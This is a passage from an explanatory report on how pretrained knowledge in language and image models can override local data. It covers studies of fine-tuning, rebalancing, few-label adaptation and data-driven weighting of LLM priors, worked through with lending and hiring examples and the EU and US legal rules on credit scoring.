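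Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested how much changing the fine-tuning data can reduce bias from pretraining in image models. They fine-tuned every layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to recognise features in photographs of celebrities. A model pretrained to tell men from women ended up more biased than models pretrained on other features for 4 of 11 tasks. This extra bias disappeared after about 512 fine-tuning pictures for earrings, but took about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more closely tied to gender in these photographs.

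Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct bias by changing the mix of pictures. In one test, men made up 80% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a model pretrained on general photographs had a false alarm rate that differed by 46 percentage points between men and women. Raising women's share of the people with bags from 20% to 30% reduced the difference to 27 points and left the AUROC at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was 5 points and the AUROC 0.85. Because collecting suitable pictures costs money, they also tried giving more weight to pictures they already had. This worked less well: when the weighting raised women's share to 40%, the difference was 17 points.

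Adding a few fine-tuning examples also helped with groups that were poorly represented in the pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned models on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection. On that collection, a model pretrained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a model pretrained on more diverse pictures. Doubling the diverse share to 20%, which takes about 13 more pictures from the collection, raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%, a larger gain than switching to the other pretrained model.

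These results do not show that a lender can always overwrite a prior so easily. The fine-tuning photographs had the same link between gender and bags under the eyes, so some of the bias that disappeared probably came from them rather than from pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers, but some bias remained even when Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network on balanced faces. Wang and Russakovsky also expect stereotypes to transfer differently from the biases they tested.

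Rebalancing is even harder with text. Steed and colleagues balanced men's and women's biographies, and it did not help. In a table, a lender can weaken the link between a group and an outcome if the group is recorded in a column, as Li and colleagues did for race in the COMPAS data. But a loan officer's note may describe seasonal work as "back at the cannery in May". If the lender rebalances only the records that contain the word "seasonal", a language model can still connect the cannery phrase with that word.

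Arzaghi and colleagues also tested adding a copy of every record with the sex reversed, so that sex alone no longer predicts the outcome. With frozen Llama 3.1 and a regression on the employment data, the copies reduced the equalised odds gap only from 0.268 to 0.262, but copies and unlearning together reduced it to 0.167. With the fine-tuned Llama, the combination reduced the gap only from 0.275 to 0.255. On German credit, the copies lowered the accuracy of the frozen set-ups by 7 to 10 percentage points.

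Altering the records can also distort the model's probabilities. If a lender doubles the share of defaulters to give the model more defaults to learn from, the model will learn a default rate that is too high, and the lender will have to correct the scores afterwards.

### Fine-tuning for fairness in hiring

An employer that cannot change its matching system can still change the job adverts it enters. In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 (2019) to rewrite adverts so that a matching system would find a more diverse set of candidates. The system picked the candidates whose profiles were most similar to each advert. The researchers compared those candidates' gender and location with a target mix and based the training reward on the difference. The model learned small edits, such as replacing "maniacally focused on" with "dedicated to".

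The diversity score improved by 14% on adverts from the technology site Hacker News. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on job adverts without a reward for diversity had already improved it by 7%.

Results on other data were weaker. On data from a real hiring platform, women's selection rate rose from 62% to 67% of the best-performing group's rate. That increase could be chance, and the overall diversity score got slightly worse. On a set of online biographies, the gap between how often the system found relevant men and relevant women narrowed for four of five occupations, but women's relative selection rate fell from 70% to 55%.

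The method does little to stop pretrained knowledge from overriding local data. It never retrains the model that ranks the candidates, so any stereotype in that model remains. It optimises for a target mix of candidates, which the employer has to choose, rather than for how well they would do the job. Training also takes a lot of computation. All the experiments used a simulated matching system, so the effect on real applications is unknown.

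### Adapting with a few local labels

Organisations often have plenty of records from one place and very few from another. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with US census data in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They trained models on 20,000 people in one state or territory and tested them in another. They covered 2,550 pairs of places and three outcomes (income, whether someone had moved house, and public health insurance), for a total of 7,650 combinations. The task was difficult mostly because the same characteristics led to different outcomes in different places, just as seasonal work means something different in the coastal town.

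A frozen language model, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, converted each person's details into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network made predictions from those numbers. The researchers trained only this network, then adjusted it with labelled data from 32 people in the new place. They used labelled data from another 32 to choose the training settings, so the method needs 64 local labels.

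The table shows how often the method won, counting only the combinations where one method won by more than one point. Its competitors included decision-tree methods that used the original columns.

| Outcome | Embeddings, no local training | Embeddings, 32 local examples |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

General knowledge alone therefore did not help reliably. On public insurance, the same kind of network did worse with the embeddings than with the original columns. Local examples helped most when the differences between places were large. Across the 500 insurance pairs with the largest differences, the 32 examples raised the F1 score by 5.4 points, compared with 1.2 points across all pairs. On those 500 pairs, they also put the method 2.2 points ahead of a leading tree method.

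Part of that lead may come from the extra labels, because the tree methods used local examples only to choose their settings. But on two of the three outcomes, training on 32 labels and choosing settings with the other 32 also beat using all 64 to choose settings, so the local training itself helped. Adjusting the whole small network and using LoRA gave similar results.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the network general knowledge about the new state, using a Wikipedia text on its economy. After local training, this improved predictions about public insurance by 1.4 points but worsened predictions about moving house. A description of a place therefore can't be relied on to replace a few dozen records from it.

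Even 64 labels may be hard to get. The 32 people used to choose settings included 16 with each outcome. If 4% of borrowers default, a lender needs about 400 finished loans to find 16 defaulters. The experiment also did not change the language model's weights, so it does not show that 32 examples would be enough to fine-tune a model.

### Setting the trust in a prior from the data

The remedies so far are all meant to change what a model has learned. A lender can instead keep the prior and the local evidence separate and decide how much weight to give each. Zou and Liu tested ways of doing this in a regression, using frozen language models to guess the coefficients.

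The weight of a prior depends on its variance, t², and the local records can supply a value for it. Even if every guess were perfect, estimates from n local records would differ from the guesses by chance, with an average squared difference of s²/n, where s² is the noise variance. A larger difference suggests that the guesses are wrong. For uncorrelated features, this gives:

> t² = (average squared difference between guesses and local estimates) − s²/n

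If the result is negative, t² is set to zero and the prior gets all the weight. Suppose s is 1 and there are 25 records, so chance alone accounts for 0.04 of the average squared difference. If that average is 0.05, t² is 0.01 and the prior carries as much weight as s²/t², or 100, records. If the average is 0.29, t² is 0.25 and the prior carries as much weight as four records.

The same calculation gives a rough answer for the coastal lender. The prior for seasonal workers is 12% and the local rate is 4%, a squared difference of 0.0064. With 150 borrowers, chance accounts for about 0.0003 of that. The prior should therefore count as about six records instead of 1,050, which gives a combined estimate of 4.3%. A single group is weak evidence for setting this weight, because one difference can be large by luck, but this difference is about five times the standard error.

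In Zou and Liu's stress test with random coefficients, guesses from Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) raised the prediction error with 20 records by 0.095 compared with a plain prior centred on zero. Using the data to decide how much to trust the guesses cut this increase to 0.023. The plain prior was close to ideal for this test, which makes the remaining increase look larger. Compared with a vaguer prior, the adjusted prior did not raise the error.

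On three datasets where the language model's guesses were good, this protection slightly increased error. Using 20 records to decide how much to trust the guesses gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% higher than using the model's stated certainty.

A yes-or-no rule for trusting the language model's prior proved less safe than setting the degree of trust from the data. Zou and Liu's rule accepted the model's prior if its guesses were closer to the local estimates than zero was, and otherwise used the plain prior. This fails when the true effects are large. If the local estimate of a coefficient is 3, the rule accepts any guess between 0 and 6, including 0.5, which is badly wrong. In an air quality dataset, two features almost determined the outcome, so their coefficients were large. The rule accepted the guesses from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) in every trial, and the error was 17.5% higher than with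 the best classical method. Setting the degree of trust from the data reduced this excess to 4.3%.

A mixture keeps both priors instead of choosing one, and weights each by how probable it makes the local records. If the two start with equal weight and the records are three times as probable under the plain prior, the plain prior gets 75% of the weight and the language model's prior gets 25%. Across Zou and Liu's external tests, the mixture's error was at most 7.5% higher than that of whichever option turned out better, compared with 13.9% for the yes-or-no rule. On two datasets where the language model's guesses were good, the mixture kept about 90% of their benefit.

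Twenty records are too few to show reliably which prior is better, however. In the test with random coefficients, the mixture still gave the useless guesses a weight of about 0.54. It did less harm than the other methods because it gave the rest of the weight to the plain prior.

All these results come from regressions. A lender could apply the idea to a language model by averaging its score with a local model's and choosing the weights on loans that neither model trained on. It should check the weights separately for large groups, since a prior that is good on average may still be wrong about seasonal workers. For small groups, separate weights would mostly reflect chance. Zou and Liu found no significant benefit from giving each coefficient its own level of trust.

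### Choosing a simpler model

The coastal lender may be able to use a logistic regression instead of correcting a language model. A regression trained on its 2,000 records already scores seasonal workers near 4%, and in Ding's crossover benchmark, conventional models trained on the available labels usually beat frozen language models. The lender can also check the weight the regression gives to seasonal work against its records.

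To avoid losing the information in loan officers' notes, the lender could use a language model only to extract facts from them, such as the number of summers an applicant has worked for the same employer. The regression could then learn from local data how those facts relate to risk. General knowledge would still affect how the language model reads a note, but an employee can check an extracted fact against the text more easily than a risk score.

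A simple model also makes assumptions about people who are missing from the records. If no gig worker has ever borrowed from the lender, a regression whose weights all start at zero will treat gig workers like borrowers whose other details are the same, although the lender has no evidence for that either.

### Keeping the prior on purpose

For such applicants, the lender can choose a prior and record its weight. Suppose it uses a national default rate of 14% for gig workers and gives it the weight of 50 loans. Ten local loans without a default would lower the estimate to 11.7% under the counting rule. Anyone reviewing the decisions could see how much the prior contributed.

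Discriminatory records require a different approach. If the lender's officers spent years refusing seasonal workers who would have repaid, a method that uses the data to decide how much to trust the prior will treat a fair prior as wrong and give it less weight with every additional record. The lender has to set the weight by hand or leave those decisions out of the training data. The most direct way to get repayment records for the people it used to refuse is to lend to some of them and accept the losses from extra defaults.

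A lender should test a prior for bias before relying on it in this way, since the direction of bias varies between models. Agreement with the records does not show that a prior is unbiased because, as Zou and Liu point out, their methods will treat a prior as reliable if it is biased in the same direction as the data. If the officers' decisions and the pretraining text were both biased against seasonal workers, every comparison between them would appear to confirm the prior.

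### What the law asks

The EU AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals and the screening of job applicants as high-risk uses. Article 10(4), as adopted in 2024, requires the data sets used to train, validate and test such systems to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use them, as far as the system's purpose requires.

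This duty does not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, which include Article 10, will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as credit and hiring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

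A lender could satisfy a rule about data and still have a model whose pretrained knowledge overrides that data, as the coastal lender does with records from its own town. Because the rule also covers test data, a lender that checks its predictions group by group on local cases would be more likely to find the error. Such checks may need sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity. The amendments extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

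In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives people a right to the specific principal reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. It also cannot safely copy a language model's explanation, since Agarwal and colleagues found models citing poor credit history when the application contained none. For a seasonal worker, "seasonal employment" might accurately describe what lowered the score, even though the lender's own records show that such borrowers default less often than others.
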